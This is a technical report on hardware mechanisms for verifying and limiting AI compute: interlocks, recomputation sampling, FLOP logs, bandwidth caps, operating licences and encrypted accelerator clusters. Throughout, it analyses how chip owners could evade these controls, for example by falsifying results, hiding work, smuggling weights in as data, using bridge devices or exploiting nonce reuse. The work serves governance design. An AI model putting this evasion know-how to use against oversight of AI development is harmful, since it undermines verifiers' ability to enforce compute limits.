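P = 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

If 1% of the operations are false, 300 checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 0.1% are false, the same chance requires about 3,000 checks. The total number of operations doesn't affect this probability, so 300 checks work as well for a billion operations as for a million.

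Petrie and Aarne would like the processor to have 1/192 of a Blackwell chip's computing power, though they think less could be workable. With that much power, it could repeat about one in 192 of the accelerator's operations. At their rough estimate of ten equally large accelerator operations a second, 300 full checks would take 96 minutes.

Checking only part of each result takes much less computation. One entry in the product of two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices depends on one row and one column, which together hold 32 KB of two-byte numbers. Calculating it takes about 16,000 operations, compared with 1.1 trillion for the whole product. If the accelerator skipped the multiplication and made up the result, checking almost any entry would expose it. The processor is therefore more likely to catch this kind of cheating by checking one entry in each of 300 products than by checking 300 entries in one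 product.

The formula assumes that a false operation always fails its check, but this may not hold. The accelerator could overwrite the inputs before the processor reads them by DMA, or it could falsify its replies. It could also skip a multiplication and calculate only the entries that the processor asks for. To prevent this, the accelerator would have to commit to the whole result, for instance by sending a hash of it, before the processor picks its sample. Results that have already crossed the link don't need this commitment, because the interlock can keep its own copy or hash.

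The processor also has to account for the size of each operation. If 0.1% of the operations contain 10% of the arithmetic, an owner could falsify only those, and a check on an operation picked uniformly at random would have only a 0.1% chance (*f*) of hitting one. Sampling in proportion to the declared arithmetic raises *f* to 10%, so 29 checks give a 95% chance of catching at least one falsified operation.

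Honest results may also differ slightly from the recomputed ones, because different hardware rounds numbers differently and adds them in a different order. The processor therefore has to tolerate small differences, which a cheater could exploit. It must also make very few mistakes. If 100,000 accelerators each undergo one check a second, one false mismatch per billion checks produces about nine false alarms a day. Baker and colleagues think developers could remove the random variation from inference with little overhead, but training is harder to reproduce exactly.

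Even a perfect match shows only that the declared operation gives the declared result. The owner may have obtained the result in some other way. For example, Baker and colleagues describe training code that only copies finished weights that the owner has hidden in its training data. Every step of this code would pass recomputation. They suggest further constraints, such as starting weights and a data order that the owner can show to be random. An interlock could add constraints on timing, because it records when data arrived and when results left.

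### Undeclared work and idle capacity

The processor picks its samples from the owner's declaration, so it cannot sample an operation that the owner leaves out. Every entry in the declaration could be true even if half of the accelerator's work were missing from it. Baker and colleagues therefore have the verifier of a known data centre confirm separately that the declared work took place and that no other large-scale work did.

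For the latter, the verifier has to account for the machine's time. Scher and Thiergart describe a registry of each chip's activity, which a data centre would use to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. They warn that this is hard to show with most ways of classifying workloads. In one version from Baker and colleagues, the verifier calculates how long the declared work should have taken:

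chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of the chip's peak speed that the workload can reach. It varies from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload and the hardware, and about 50% is common in training.

The result is sensitive to the verifier's estimate of utilisation. If the verifier assumes 50% but an honest owner reaches only 40%, the declared work accounts for 80% of the chip-hours, and the owner can't explain the rest. If the verifier assumes 40% and the owner reaches 50%, the declared work seems to fill all the chip-hours but needs only 80% of them, so the owner can use the other 20% in secret. Baker and colleagues prefer a high estimate, and suggest that the verifier give owners with lower utilisation technical help to reach it.

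Small gaps matter in large clusters. A 10% gap in a cluster of 100,000 H100s is equivalent to 10,000 H100s, which could do 10²⁶ operations in about 117 days at half their peak eight-bit rate.

An owner could also fill the gap by declaring work that never took place. Baker and colleagues give three examples: declaring the same job several times, adding calculations that don't affect the result, and declaring inference whose answers the owner can predict with less computation. The verifier could look for duplicates and ask for the intermediate results of inference. Baker and colleagues consider useless calculations the hardest of the three to detect. A guarantee processor that checks each operation as it happens makes invented work harder to declare, provided the accelerator has to commit to real results on time. The processor would still need power measurements or other evidence that the accelerator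 was not doing other work at the same time.

### The distributed FLOP log

Some rules limit the total computation behind a model, usually in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A developer could break such a limit by claiming that 80% of a data centre is serving users when all of it is training one model. It could also describe the stages of one long training run as separate projects. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose a log that follows the data from one accelerator to the next. It counts all the computation that could have influenced a result:

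1. The operator turns each accelerator off for long enough to clear its memory, then turns it on again.
2. The accelerator's interlock creates a new session identifier and sets the FLOP count for that session to zero. The count rises as the accelerator works.
3. When the accelerator sends data to another accelerator, its interlock puts its entire log in front of the data as a prefix.
4. The receiving interlock adds any sources that are new to it. For a source already in its log, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

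Suppose accelerator A does 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to B, which does 1,000 FLOP and sends its own result back.

| Event | A's log | B's log |
|---|---|---|
| A computes | A: 2,000 | B: 0 |
| B receives A's data | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 0 |
| B computes | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |
| A receives B's data | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |

Both logs now add up to 3,000 FLOP, which is correct. If each interlock kept only a single total, B would report 3,000 and A would add this to its own 2,000, counting A's work twice and arriving at 5,000. Keeping only the larger total would avoid this error, but it would undercount if two accelerators did 2,000 and 1,000 FLOP independently and then combined their results, giving 2,000 instead of 3,000.

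The two logs can later differ. If A does another 500 FLOP, B's entry for A stays at 2,000 until B receives more data from A, because the later work cannot yet have affected anything in B.

Long messages complicate this, since an accelerator may still be calculating the end of a message after its interlock has sent the prefix. Petrie and Aarne propose that the interlock add an allowance to the count in the prefix and stop the message if the accelerator exceeds it. The interlock would also hold back incoming data until the message is complete, so that the data can't influence the message. The allowance doesn't accumulate as messages go back and forth, because the receiver keeps the highest count instead of adding the counts together. But holding data back takes memory. A Blackwell GPU can receive 900 GB/s over NVLink, so one millisecond of traffic would take up 0.9 GB.

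When data leaves the cluster, a signed certificate containing the full log can accompany it. If a developer later combines two results, the shared session identifiers show which work the results have in common. A certificate could presumably also accompany a checkpoint, so that the count continues when training restarts after a failure.

The log can overstate the computation behind a model because it counts everything that could have influenced the data. If a cluster that serves users sends one short message to a cluster that is training a small model, all the serving work in the serving cluster's log counts toward the new model. To avoid this, developers would have to keep unrelated projects apart or restart the accelerators between them.

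The log can also miss work, such as the failed attempts at generating reasoning examples for training that Petrie and Aarne mention. If an accelerator produces only failures and sends nothing, its work doesn't appear in any other log, although the search for good examples required it. A more basic weakness is that the local counts have to come from performance counters, kernels or power measurements, and any error in the counts carries over into the log.

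### Earlier work disguised as outside data

A developer could try to reset the count by exporting a partly trained model and bringing it back as ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose that the interlock record the amount and a hash of all data entering from outside. An auditor would inspect the data separately, perhaps tracing random samples to their sources, and sign the same hash to confirm that people had produced the data. Small amounts could enter unexplained, but the interlock would keep a running total of them.

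These small amounts can add up across pods. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a pod of 128 accelerators training Llama 3.1 takes in about 45 KB of text a second. At that rate, 36 GB of weights would take about nine days to enter through one pod and a little over two hours through a hundred pods. The limit on unexplained data therefore has to cover the whole cluster.

Weights disguised as text would probably look odd to an auditor who compared them with ordinary writing. Text written by an earlier model is harder to recognise, and it can pass on some of what that model learned. Baker and colleagues also warn that someone could plant a hidden message in a public dataset. They suggest accepting only datasets old enough to make this impractically slow, though models would then train on less recent data.

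Petrie and Aarne propose a similar delay as an alternative to inspecting the data. The interlock would accept data only if an auditor or a public blockchain had recorded its hash a certain time earlier. If the system stops every workload at 10²⁶ FLOP and the delay is three months, they calculate that reaching 10²⁷ FLOP would need ten restarts and at least 30 months. But ten runs have only nine gaps between them, so the delays add up to 27 months, plus computing time.

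Much shorter delays might stop a developer from secretly joining two clusters that work at the same time, because training needs frequent exchanges. Petrie and Aarne think a few seconds could be enough, and the interlock could hold the data for that long itself. However, chatbot users would wait those extra seconds for every answer. The delay also works less well against training methods that exchange data only once every hundred steps or more.

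*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes sending the recorded hashes and the original data to a secure cluster that the verifier trusts. The cluster would analyze the data without showing it to the verifier. The proposal works only if the owner cannot hide much information in approved traffic, including in its timing.

### How large the records would be

Petrie and Aarne assume that each accelerator runs ten kernels a second and that describing each kernel in the compute graph takes 1 KB. That makes 10 KB/s per accelerator, or about 26 GB a month. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators would produce 1 GB/s, and a cluster of a million would produce 10 GB/s. This is too much data for every processor to keep a copy of the whole graph, so the processors would have to analyse it in parts, perhaps each time the developer saves the weights.

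The estimate of ten kernels a second looks much too low for large models. In the training example from Avesani and colleagues, all-reduces come every 1.5 milliseconds in the forward pass and every 3 milliseconds in the backward pass, an average of about 440 a second. The graph has to include each of these transfers and at least one matrix multiplication before it, which makes at least about 890 records a second, roughly 90 times the estimate. At 1 KB per record, an accelerator would produce 2.3 TB a month, and a cluster of 100,000 would produce 89 GB/s. Decoding could need even more records. A model with 100 layers that runs one kernel per layer and generates 50 tokens a second for each user launches 5,000 kernels a second.

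The records could also be much smaller than 1 KB. Training repeats nearly the same sequence of kernels thousands of times, so the processor could store the sequence once and record only the changes. This would help less with mixture-of-experts models, whose routing changes with every batch. Petrie and Aarne want enough storage in the processor for months of logs, so the size of a compressed record is worth measuring before anyone designs the chip.

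The FLOP log is more compact because it has only one entry per source. A session identifier takes 16 bytes and the count takes 12, so a million sources need about 28 MB, which Petrie and Aarne round to 30 MB. Entries for outside data are longer, since a hash takes 32 bytes. Storing such a log is easy, but the interlock also has to send it with every message. Petrie and Aarne call the extra 30 MB insignificant compared with the gigabytes that accelerators typically exchange.

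That is reasonable for a large transfer of gradients, but many messages are much smaller. The earlier example model, with a width of 16,384, had training messages of 268 MB, and the log would add 11% to each. If eight GPUs use a ring all-reduce, they split each message into pieces of about 34 MB, and a full log on every piece would nearly double the traffic. When the same model decodes for 100 users, its messages are only 3.3 MB, so the log would make them about ten times as large. The receiving interlock would also have to compare a million entries for each message, hundreds of times a second.

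A million accelerators is an extreme case. For a cluster of 16,000, the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 run, the log takes less than half a megabyte. But a small cluster can still have a long log, because if a model's weights carry the record of the million accelerators that trained it, every message from the accelerators that serve it carries that record too. To shorten the log, the interlocks could replace the entries for finished sessions with a single total and keep the full list elsewhere, in case someone later combines the model with related work.

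Petrie and Aarne also suggest that some devices could summarise the counts for a group. If each rack of 72 accelerators counted as one source, a log for a million accelerators would shrink to about 0.4 MB and add 12% to the 3.3 MB messages. All the work in a rack would then count as a contribution to anything that leaves it. An interlock at the edge of the rack could not attribute the work much more precisely, because it cannot observe the data that the accelerators exchange over NVLink.

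## Blocking and admitting workloads and firmware

Logs and random checks can reveal forbidden work on an accelerator, but often only after it has started. To prevent such work, a guarantee processor has to withhold something the accelerator needs until a check has passed. The accelerator needs firmware when it starts up, then a map of its memory, the code of each kernel and a signal to run it.

### From the driver to the accelerator

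When a program on the CPU asks an NVIDIA GPU to multiply two matrices, the driver (the CPU software that controls the GPU) has already started the chip. Part of the GPU's firmware came from a flash memory chip on the board, and the driver sent another part over the host interface. The driver then writes page tables, which record where in HBM or the CPU's memory each address lies, and copies the multiplication kernel's machine code into the GPU's memory.

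Finally, the driver puts a launch command in a queue, with the addresses of the code and matrices and the number of parallel threads. It then writes to a GPU register called a doorbell, which prompts the GPU to fetch the command from the queue by DMA.

An interlock could hold the traffic at each of these points. Most entries in the table are inferences from how GPUs work.

| Point | What crosses | What the processor could check | How it could refuse |
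|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware loading | Firmware from flash or from the driver | Signature, version, presence on an agreed list | Keep the accelerator or its link in reset |
| Memory set-up | Page tables | Which areas hold code, and who may write to them | Drop the write |
| Kernel transfer | Machine code | Hash, signature, declared operation | Drop the code or withhold its decryption key |
| Launch | Command and doorbell | Licence, size of the job, remaining allowance | Hold the command, or release commands slowly |

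Accelerators with secure boot already check that the manufacturer has signed their firmware. Petrie and Aarne describe rollback protection, which also requires the firmware's version number to exceed a value in secure memory, so that an owner cannot reinstall an old version with a known flaw. But a signature shows only that firmware is genuine. A guarantee processor could also require the firmware's hash to be on a list that the owner and verifier have agreed on. It could not check firmware built into the chip, because that firmware never crosses a link.

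The check on a kernel's code can be fairly slow, because the code normally crosses the link only once. Launch checks have to be much faster. At 5,000 kernels a second, as in the earlier decoding example, there are 200 microseconds for each launch. That is enough time to look up the code's address in a table of approved kernels and subtract the job's size from an allowance, but probably not enough to analyse the code again. The processor also has to check the launch command as the GPU fetches it. If it checked only when the doorbell rang, the CPU could change the command in the queue afterwards.

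Dropping a write over PCIe is simple because the write needs no reply. A read does need a reply, so the interlock should return an error rather than leave the requesting device waiting. Withholding a key lets the traffic pass but makes it useless, provided the guarantee processor controls the keys. Slowing kernel launches is a milder penalty. In the decoding example, a limit of 500 launches a second would cut each user's output from 50 tokens a second to 5, unless the owner combined the work into fewer kernels.

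Closing the links does not stop work that is already inside the package. A model that trains on its own output could continue for days behind a closed interlock. The guarantee processor therefore also needs a way to reset the accelerator or cut its power.

### Titan and Cerberus

Google and Microsoft already place security chips between a server's processor and its boot firmware. The chips sit on the SPI bus, a simple, comparatively slow connection to the flash memory that holds the firmware.

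ACM Queue's *Securing the Boot Process* (2019) describes Google's Titan chip. When the machine powers on, Titan holds it in reset and runs its own code first. Titan observes every byte of boot firmware that passes from the flash to the main CPU, so it can verify even the first instruction. Google released an open-source version, OpenTitan, in October 2019, and Petrie and Aarne suggest it as a possible starting point for a guarantee processor.

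Microsoft's Cerberus chip intercepts the host's accesses to flash so that it can continuously measure and attest to them, according to Microsoft's description in SiliconANGLE (2017). The first blueprint covered only motherboard firmware, but Microsoft's *Project Cerberus* now also lists peripherals, including network cards, among the components whose integrity the chip can help validate. A Microsoft patent, *Serial peripheral interface filter for processor security* (Kelly, Weimer and colleagues, 2020), describes a filter in the same position that covers writes to the flash as well as reads.

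These chips are good evidence that a small device can control how a much larger processor starts. A guarantee processor could do the same for an accelerator, after first verifying its own firmware. Checking workloads is harder. A server's boot firmware changes only occasionally, and the manufacturer can sign each version, but developers write new kernels all the time, and compilers generate more for particular models and matrix sizes. A list of approved hashes would soon be out of date, so the verifier would also have to accept code from an approved compiler.

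An accelerator that starts with genuine firmware can still train a forbidden model, so the guarantee processor has to keep checking workloads for as long as the chip runs.

A separate chip such as Cerberus leaves a stretch of wire between the check and the processor, where an owner with tools could substitute other data. An interlock without an enclosure has the same weakness. An online guide, also titled *Project Cerberus*, compares Cerberus with Intel's Boot Guard, which starts its check from microcode inside the CPU. Cerberus covers more of the machine's firmware, but the guide lists protection against attacks on the hardware bus as a feature of Boot Guard.

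### Operating licences

Petrie and Aarne suggest that the accelerator need a fresh licence from time to time, because approval given only at start-up could last until someone turns the machine off. Each licence would specify a minimum version of the guarantee processor's software. The processor would stop the accelerator if the accelerator had run too long without a new licence or if its own software was older than the minimum. Otherwise, an owner could avoid a new rule by not installing it. Voluntary updates are enough for a verifier who only wants evidence, because the processor's signed statement shows which rules it applied.

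A licence can arrive through any channel, including a data diode into an isolated data centre. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* also mentions licences for computations of a certain size. Smaller computations would not need a licence, but the processor would have to measure the size correctly.

A three-month licence lets an owner ignore a new rule for up to three months, while a much shorter one burdens operators with frequent renewals. The processor also needs to measure time, for which Petrie and Aarne consider a secure clock or a counter of the chip's cycles. With a counter, an owner could leave the chip idle and save permitted time for later. They suggest usage reports might reduce this risk.

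Enforcing the licence at the link, unlike enforcing it in the accelerator's firmware, does not require the manufacturer to write or sign anything. But whoever issues the licences can shut down the accelerators by refusing to renew their licences. Petrie and Aarne discuss a permanent, irrevocable fallback that would let the accelerator run at reduced speed. A fallback that is too fast would make the licence much less effective, while one that is too slow would give the owner little protection. Nobody could fix a security flaw in the fallback without the users' cooperation.

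### Ways around the check

A check on the link covers the bytes that crossed it, but the code in HBM may change afterwards. Another device could overwrite an approved kernel, or a running kernel could write new instructions. The interlock can refuse incoming writes to areas that hold code, and the processor can read the code back by DMA and compare its hash before an important launch. Neither measure stops a kernel that changes code between the hash comparison and the launch. To prevent this, the accelerator itself would have to stop programs from writing to code, and the verifier would have to trust it to do so. Petrie and Aarne warn that checks could be mistimed, but also that strict timing could rule out useful overlapping operations.

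The interlock's exact position matters because some transfers bypass the CPU. In many servers, a NIC and an accelerator connect to the same PCIe switch, and the NIC can write directly to HBM. An interlock at the accelerator's port would catch this transfer, but one between the CPU and the switch would miss it. Code could also arrive from another GPU over NVLink, so a verifier who wants to control kernels also needs an interlock on that link.

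NVIDIA's programming tools let a kernel running on the accelerator launch other kernels without a command from the CPU, which is called dynamic parallelism. The guarantee processor could refuse kernels that use this feature, or approve such a kernel only together with everything it can launch. Either way, it would have to find the launches in the machine code, and an interpreter inside an approved kernel would still evade this check.

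The host interface in NVIDIA's newest racks makes this harder. Over NVLink-C2C, a GPU can read the CPU's memory with the same kind of instruction it uses to read its own. One approved kernel could therefore run for hours, watch a location in the CPU's memory and begin a new task whenever the CPU changed the value there. The interlock would receive a stream of small reads with no kernel transfer and no doorbell. The interlock could limit how long a kernel runs or which CPU addresses the kernel may read, but some legitimate programs also use long-running kernels.

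A designer could avoid the problem by putting the CPU inside the boundary, as a NIC-based design for a whole rack does, but the guarantee processor can then no longer control individual kernels.

### False refusals and failed processors

A false refusal does the most damage in a large training run whose accelerators have to stay synchronized, because one stopped chip can halt all of them. If each guarantee processor in a cluster of 16,000 accelerators wrongly stopped its chip once in ten years, the cluster would halt about 4.4 times a day. Meta's Llama run had 8.6 interruptions a day from all causes.

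*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev et al., 2026) simulates a similar problem, ordinary hardware failures, assuming that each chip is interrupted once a year. With 150,000 chips, an ordinary training run does useful work only 72% of the time. This rises to 88% if the run can continue with fewer chips, and to 98% if the chips also form eight groups that train separately and combine their results. A guarantee processor that made one mistake a year per chip would presumably waste about as much training time, if operators could correct its mistakes as quickly as they deal with hardware failures.

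That may be optimistic, because a developer may not want to show an inspector the workload that the processor refused. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the developer reproduce the mistake with a small, harmless workload instead. The developer would still need a way to resume work in the meantime. An emergency override would allow this, but it would be an obvious target for a cheater, so it should probably require the same approvals as a change to the rules.

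If a guarantee processor fails and the verifier only needs evidence, the accelerator can keep running and the record will show a gap. If the guarantee processor has to prevent a workload, it must block traffic when it fails. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers, which would run the same instructions and decide by majority. One could then fail without stopping the accelerator. They also note that using several suppliers may increase the risk that one compromised processor sabotages the chip.

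A designer could also allow a short grace period in which the accelerator can only save a checkpoint. The designer would need to limit the number of grace periods, since an owner could cause failures on purpose. The 2024 flexHEG memo considers a far harsher response for the tamper protection. A circuit that needs power would hold back a destructive charge, so a loss of all power would destroy the chip. This would prevent attacks while the power is off, but the owner would lose an accelerator if the battery went flat.

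The training method that Douillard and colleagues describe can leave out a group that has stopped and continue with the others. This makes false refusals less disruptive, but it also weakens correct ones. Blocking one group in a forbidden run would remove only that group's contribution, so the refusal has to reach every group's interlocks to stop the run.

### Bandwidth caps

A bandwidth cap avoids most of these difficulties because the interlock only has to count bytes. The interlock keeps an allowance that grows at a fixed rate and subtracts the size of each packet it sends. If the allowance is smaller than the next packet, it holds that packet until the allowance has grown enough. This works on encrypted traffic and with any make of accelerator, and a processor in a NIC can do it.

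The cap relies on gradients being much larger than text. A link capped at 1 GB/s takes 13.5 minutes to carry the 810 GB of gradients from the 405-billion-parameter Llama model in one direction. A pod that exchanged all its gradients after every 6.2-second batch would therefore train about 130 times more slowly. The cap would barely slow the text that the pod reads or writes.

Scher and Thiergart propose a much lower cap, 1 megabit per second (Mb/s) in each direction for a pod of 128 H100s. That is 125 KB/s, somewhat more than the 85 KB/s they estimate for prompts. The cap accounts for training methods that need 10,000 times less communication than ordinary training, and would slow even those about 100-fold. A single pod could still train by itself, but at the H100's peak eight-bit rate it would take about 12.5 years to reach 10²⁶ operations.

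They also check whether pods could split a model by layers and exchange activations instead of gradients. For a model of width 5,000, the cap would let through 12.5 tokens a second. Compressing the activations 100-fold would raise this to 1,250, still about 2,000 times slower than the rate at which Llama was trained.

Such a low cap hinders ordinary work such as loading the 405-billion-parameter model, which would take 75 days. Scher and Thiergart would therefore use equipment with a physical switch between 1 Mb/s and, for example, 400 Gb/s, at which the model loads in about 16 seconds. Operators could select the fast setting perhaps once every 48 hours, and inspectors could check the switch by camera. An interlock could improve on this by raising only the incoming limit and admitting only a model whose hash the verifier has approved. The outgoing limit would stay in place, so the pod could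 not send its gradients to others during loading.

Text serving would also have to stay within the cap. At 17 bits a token, 1 Mb/s carries about 59,000 tokens a second, and a faster generation of accelerators might need more. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that pods might be unable to generate images or video. Moving a KV cache to shared storage, which NVIDIA's current racks support, would also be impractical. The cap works only if pods have no other connection. Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing pods in metal cages that block radio signals, because a hidden transmitter as fast as a 5G phone could carry about 500 Mb/s.

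### Training with little communication

Recent results suggest that a cap of 1 GB/s is far too high. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports a simulation of training across eight data centres in which its method needed 0.84 Gb/s, compared with 198 Gb/s for ordinary data-parallel training. A cap of 1 GB/s is 8 Gb/s, more than nine times what that method needed. In a real test, Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over connections of 2 to 5 Gb/s.

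In this method, each group of accelerators trains its own copy of the model on its own data. The method divides the model's weights into 24 pieces, and the groups combine only one piece at each step, so they exchange each piece once every 24 steps. They keep training during each exchange. Douillard and colleagues matched the quality of ordinary training on models of up to 9 billion parameters. In a test on a smaller model, compressing the updates from 16 bits a value to 4 raised the model's error by only 0.09%.

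If the same settings worked for 405 billion parameters, each step would send about 8.4 GB. At 1 GB/s that takes 8.4 seconds, compared with 6.2 seconds of computing, so the cap would lengthen training by about a third instead of 130-fold. Exchanging each piece every 100 steps would remove that delay. Nobody has shown that the method works as well at this size, but a verifier could not safely assume that it fails.

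The 1 Mb/s cap is much more effective, since sending the same 8.4 GB would take almost 19 hours. Compression alone is unlikely to overcome it. Compressing to 2 bits per value raised the error by 32%, and to 1 bit by 83%, although methods that send only some of the values may do better. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) drops the requirement that all copies of the model agree exactly after each exchange. Its results are comparable to or closely match those of the original DiLoCo method, and it copes better with failed communication. An interlock that only drops some packets may therefore do little harm to such a run.

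An estimate of training time can mislead if it assumes ordinary methods. For example, Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* calculates that ordinary data-parallel training of a 671-billion-parameter model would take 5,000 years over 60 Mb/s home internet connections. But several companies have already trained models with billions of parameters in a decentralized way, using methods that need much less bandwidth.

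Some training may not need to send gradients between pods. Scher and Thiergart warn that most of the computation could go into generating text for a model to learn from. Many pods could produce that text and send it out within the cap, while one pod trained the model. An interlock that only counts bytes could not distinguish this traffic from answers to users.

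## Encrypting the links with keys the processor controls

A bandwidth cap, like any other check on a link, does nothing if the owner gets inside the enclosure and runs a cable around the interlock. Encryption can't prevent this, but it can make an accelerator tampered with this way much less useful. Suppose every interlock rejects data without a valid authentication tag, as military encryptors do. If only guarantee processors can issue the keys for these tags, an accelerator with a bypassed interlock cannot exchange data with one whose interlock still works.

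Accelerators with bypassed interlocks could still exchange data with one another, so the owner could run a forbidden job on them but would have to bypass the interlock on every accelerator the job needs. For a large training run, that could mean opening 10,000 enclosures, which is much slower and harder to hide than opening one. Petrie and Aarne note that whether this is feasible would depend on the equipment available, how long each modification takes, how much it costs, and how often it succeeds.

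Tampering can also destroy the device's keys. Petrie and colleagues propose that the enclosure erase the private key when it detects an intrusion, after which the device could no longer join a cluster. Another option is a physically unclonable function, which derives a key from measurements of a physical object, such as a conductive mesh in the enclosure wall, each time the device needs the key. Cutting the mesh would change the measurements and so destroy the key, even without a battery. But deriving the key may take seconds, so Petrie and Aarne expect this method would also need active sensors to stop some attacks.

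### Where the encryption takes place

The interlock can encrypt the data itself before the data leaves the enclosure. The accelerator then sends unencrypted data to the interlock and needs no changes, and the guarantee processor can read everything in the buffer. However, the encryption hardware has to run at line rate, which for a NIC means 800 or ideally 1,600 Gb/s. The link between the accelerator and the interlock also remains unencrypted, so an owner who reaches that link on two accelerators can connect them directly and bypass the encryption.

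Alternatively, encryption engines in the accelerator or the NIC can encrypt the link traffic with keys that the guarantee processor gives them. The guarantee processor handles only the keys, so it can be slow, and it closes a link by erasing or replacing a key. If the engines are on the accelerator's die and reject all untagged data, two accelerators that are connected directly can't exchange data unless both have the right keys. To read the traffic, the guarantee processor would need a copy of it, which it could decrypt in small samples.

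This second arrangement resists a bypass better but requires more trust in the manufacturer. The verifier must be sure that no hidden setting turns the engines off and that the chip never reveals a key to the owner's software. Petrie and Aarne also mention kernels that encrypt data as part of their ordinary work. They point out that the keys would have to reach those kernels safely, which is difficult if the owner writes the kernels.

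### Forming an encrypted cluster

Petrie and Aarne propose a seven-step protocol for setting up the keys. It uses public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a device's public key but only the device's private key can decrypt it. Public-key encryption is slow, so the devices use it only to exchange keys for AES-GCM, which then protects the data.

1. The operator declares which devices will send data to which others, giving a unique ID for each device.
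2. Each guarantee processor reads this graph and lists the devices to which it will send data.
3. It obtains their public keys. In the approval version, it asks an external governance system for permission, and the system returns a certificate and the keys. In the decentralized version, it finds the keys in a local table.
4. It generates a random session key and loads it into the encryption engine on its outgoing path.
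5. It encrypts the session key with each recipient's public key and sends it to that recipient.
6. The recipients decrypt the session keys and can check that they have approval to communicate with the senders.
7. The recipients load the approved keys into the engines on their incoming paths, which can then decrypt the data.

In step 5, the sender should also sign the message with its own private key. Otherwise, anybody who has a recipient's public key could send that recipient a session key and claim to be an approved device. The published steps don't mention a signature, although the devices have the keys to make one.

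The approval version gives the governance system a record of every cluster before any work starts, and the system can attach limits on bandwidth or time. But the request has to leave the data centre, so a data diode that only lets licences in would not be enough. An outage of the governance system could also prevent an operator from starting a job. The decentralized version avoids both problems, and the operator doesn't have to tell anyone outside how it arranges its machines.

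The local table is the weak point of the decentralized version, because a false entry would admit an ordinary computer as if it were a guarded accelerator. The manufacturer would typically supply the table. For an international agreement, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring the manufacturing publish its own table, so that anyone can compare them. The approval version is similarly vulnerable to theft of the governance system's keys.

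Setting up the keys could take a while in a large cluster. If each of 72 accelerators sends data to all the others, the processors have to encrypt session keys 5,112 times in total. For 16,000 accelerators, the total is about 256 million, or 16,000 for each processor. Most clusters would need far fewer, since in a ring all-reduce each accelerator sends to only one neighbour.

### One key for each sender

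AI workloads often send the same data to many devices, so in this protocol all of a sender's recipients share one session key. This lets the sender encrypt each message once instead of once for each recipient.

The disadvantage is that if every accelerator in a rack of 72 sends to all the others, each holds all 72 session keys. An attacker who extracts the keys from one accelerator can then read all the traffic in the rack. The attacker can also forge messages, because AES-GCM uses the same key to make a tag and to check it. With separate keys for each pair, the attacker could read and forge only traffic to or from the compromised accelerator.

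To limit forgery, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each sender occasionally sign a hash of what it has sent, using a private key that no recipient has. A recipient would then discover a forged message at the next signature. The signatures don't stop the attacker from reading messages, and lost packets complicate the scheme because the sender and recipient would calculate different hashes. Once the operator finds the compromised device, every sender that shared a key with it needs a new key.

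Network switches that only forward data don't need keys, but NVLink switches also add partial sums from several GPUs, which they can't do with encrypted data. AES-GCM combines each message with a different pseudo-random stream, so the sum of two encrypted messages is useless to the recipient and has no valid tag. Petrie and Aarne would therefore make such switches members of the cluster, with their own guarantee processors. A switch would decrypt the data, add it and encrypt the result with its own session key. It would hold the key of every GPU that sends to it, so it would need at least as much physical protection as an accelerator.

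The GPUs could instead do all the addition themselves, but this would increase traffic. NVIDIA's current protected mode seems to take this approach. Asad and Grunseid (2026) report in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that the mode blocks multicast through the switches. NVIDIA equates this feature with the switches' arithmetic in its software documentation.

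### Confining work to a fixed set of accelerators

Whoever controls the keys also controls which accelerators can work together. If a rule limits a training run to 500 accelerators, the governance system can withhold keys for a larger group. Thousands of other accelerators may be on the same network, but they can't decrypt the group's traffic or send the group anything with a valid tag. Petrie and Aarne compare this to an earlier proposal called Fixed Set. Petrie and colleagues consider a maximum cluster size as a minimal rule for small-scale uses.

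The system has to count every accelerator in the connected group. Limiting how many partners each accelerator has is not enough, since each accelerator in a ring of 10,000 has only two. Counting is simple in the approval version because the governance system receives every request. In the decentralized version, an owner could give different accelerators different graphs, each with only 500 members. The processors could prevent this by sending a hash of the graph with each session key and rejecting any sender whose hash differs from their own. All the accelerators in a connected group would then have the same graph. Petrie and Aarne don't discuss this check, but it would add very little data.

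An accelerator could also carry a partly trained model in its memory from one group to another, so when it changes groups, it should either clear its memory or keep its log of earlier computation.

Keys help less against a bridge device, which Petrie and Aarne list among the possible attacks. An ordinary computer outside two approved groups of accelerators could take results from one group and pass them to the other as input. A verifier can't completely forbid such transfers, because each group needs some contact with unguarded equipment, such as storage and users' computers. Two groups of 500 accelerators could therefore act as one group of 1,000 unless a bandwidth cap or a delay makes the bridge too slow.

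The same method can control where a finished model runs. If the guarantee processor encrypts the weights before they leave the accelerator, only the devices that receive the key can use them. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a country could use this method to let another country run its model on approved devices, with safeguards the other country could not remove.

### Nonces at the speed of NVLink

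AES-GCM forbids repeating a nonce under the same key because both messages would get the same pseudo-random stream S:

C₁ = P₁ ⊕ S and C₂ = P₂ ⊕ S, so C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂

Here P₁ and P₂ are the original messages, C₁ and C₂ are the encrypted ones, and ⊕ combines them bit by bit. Anyone who knows one original message can calculate the other. Even one repeat can also reveal the secret value behind the tags, which is enough to forge messages. Petrie and Aarne warn that it could reveal the secret key, but it does not reveal the encryption key itself. Owners are well placed to exploit this because they supply the data and so know many of the messages. With forged tags, they could feed a guarded accelerator data from an unapproved one.

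The usual nonce has 96 bits, and a sender could choose it at random. The US standard for AES-GCM allows this for at most 2³² messages (about 4.3 billion) under one key. A Blackwell GPU can send 900 GB/s over NVLink, so if each 256-byte packet were a separate message, the GPU would reach that limit in about 1.2 seconds. The chance of a repeated nonce is still tiny at that point, but it grows with the square of the number of messages, reaching about 0.1% after an hour and 44% after a day. In a cluster of 16,000 GPUs sending at that rate, about 16 keys would have a repeated nonce within the first hour.

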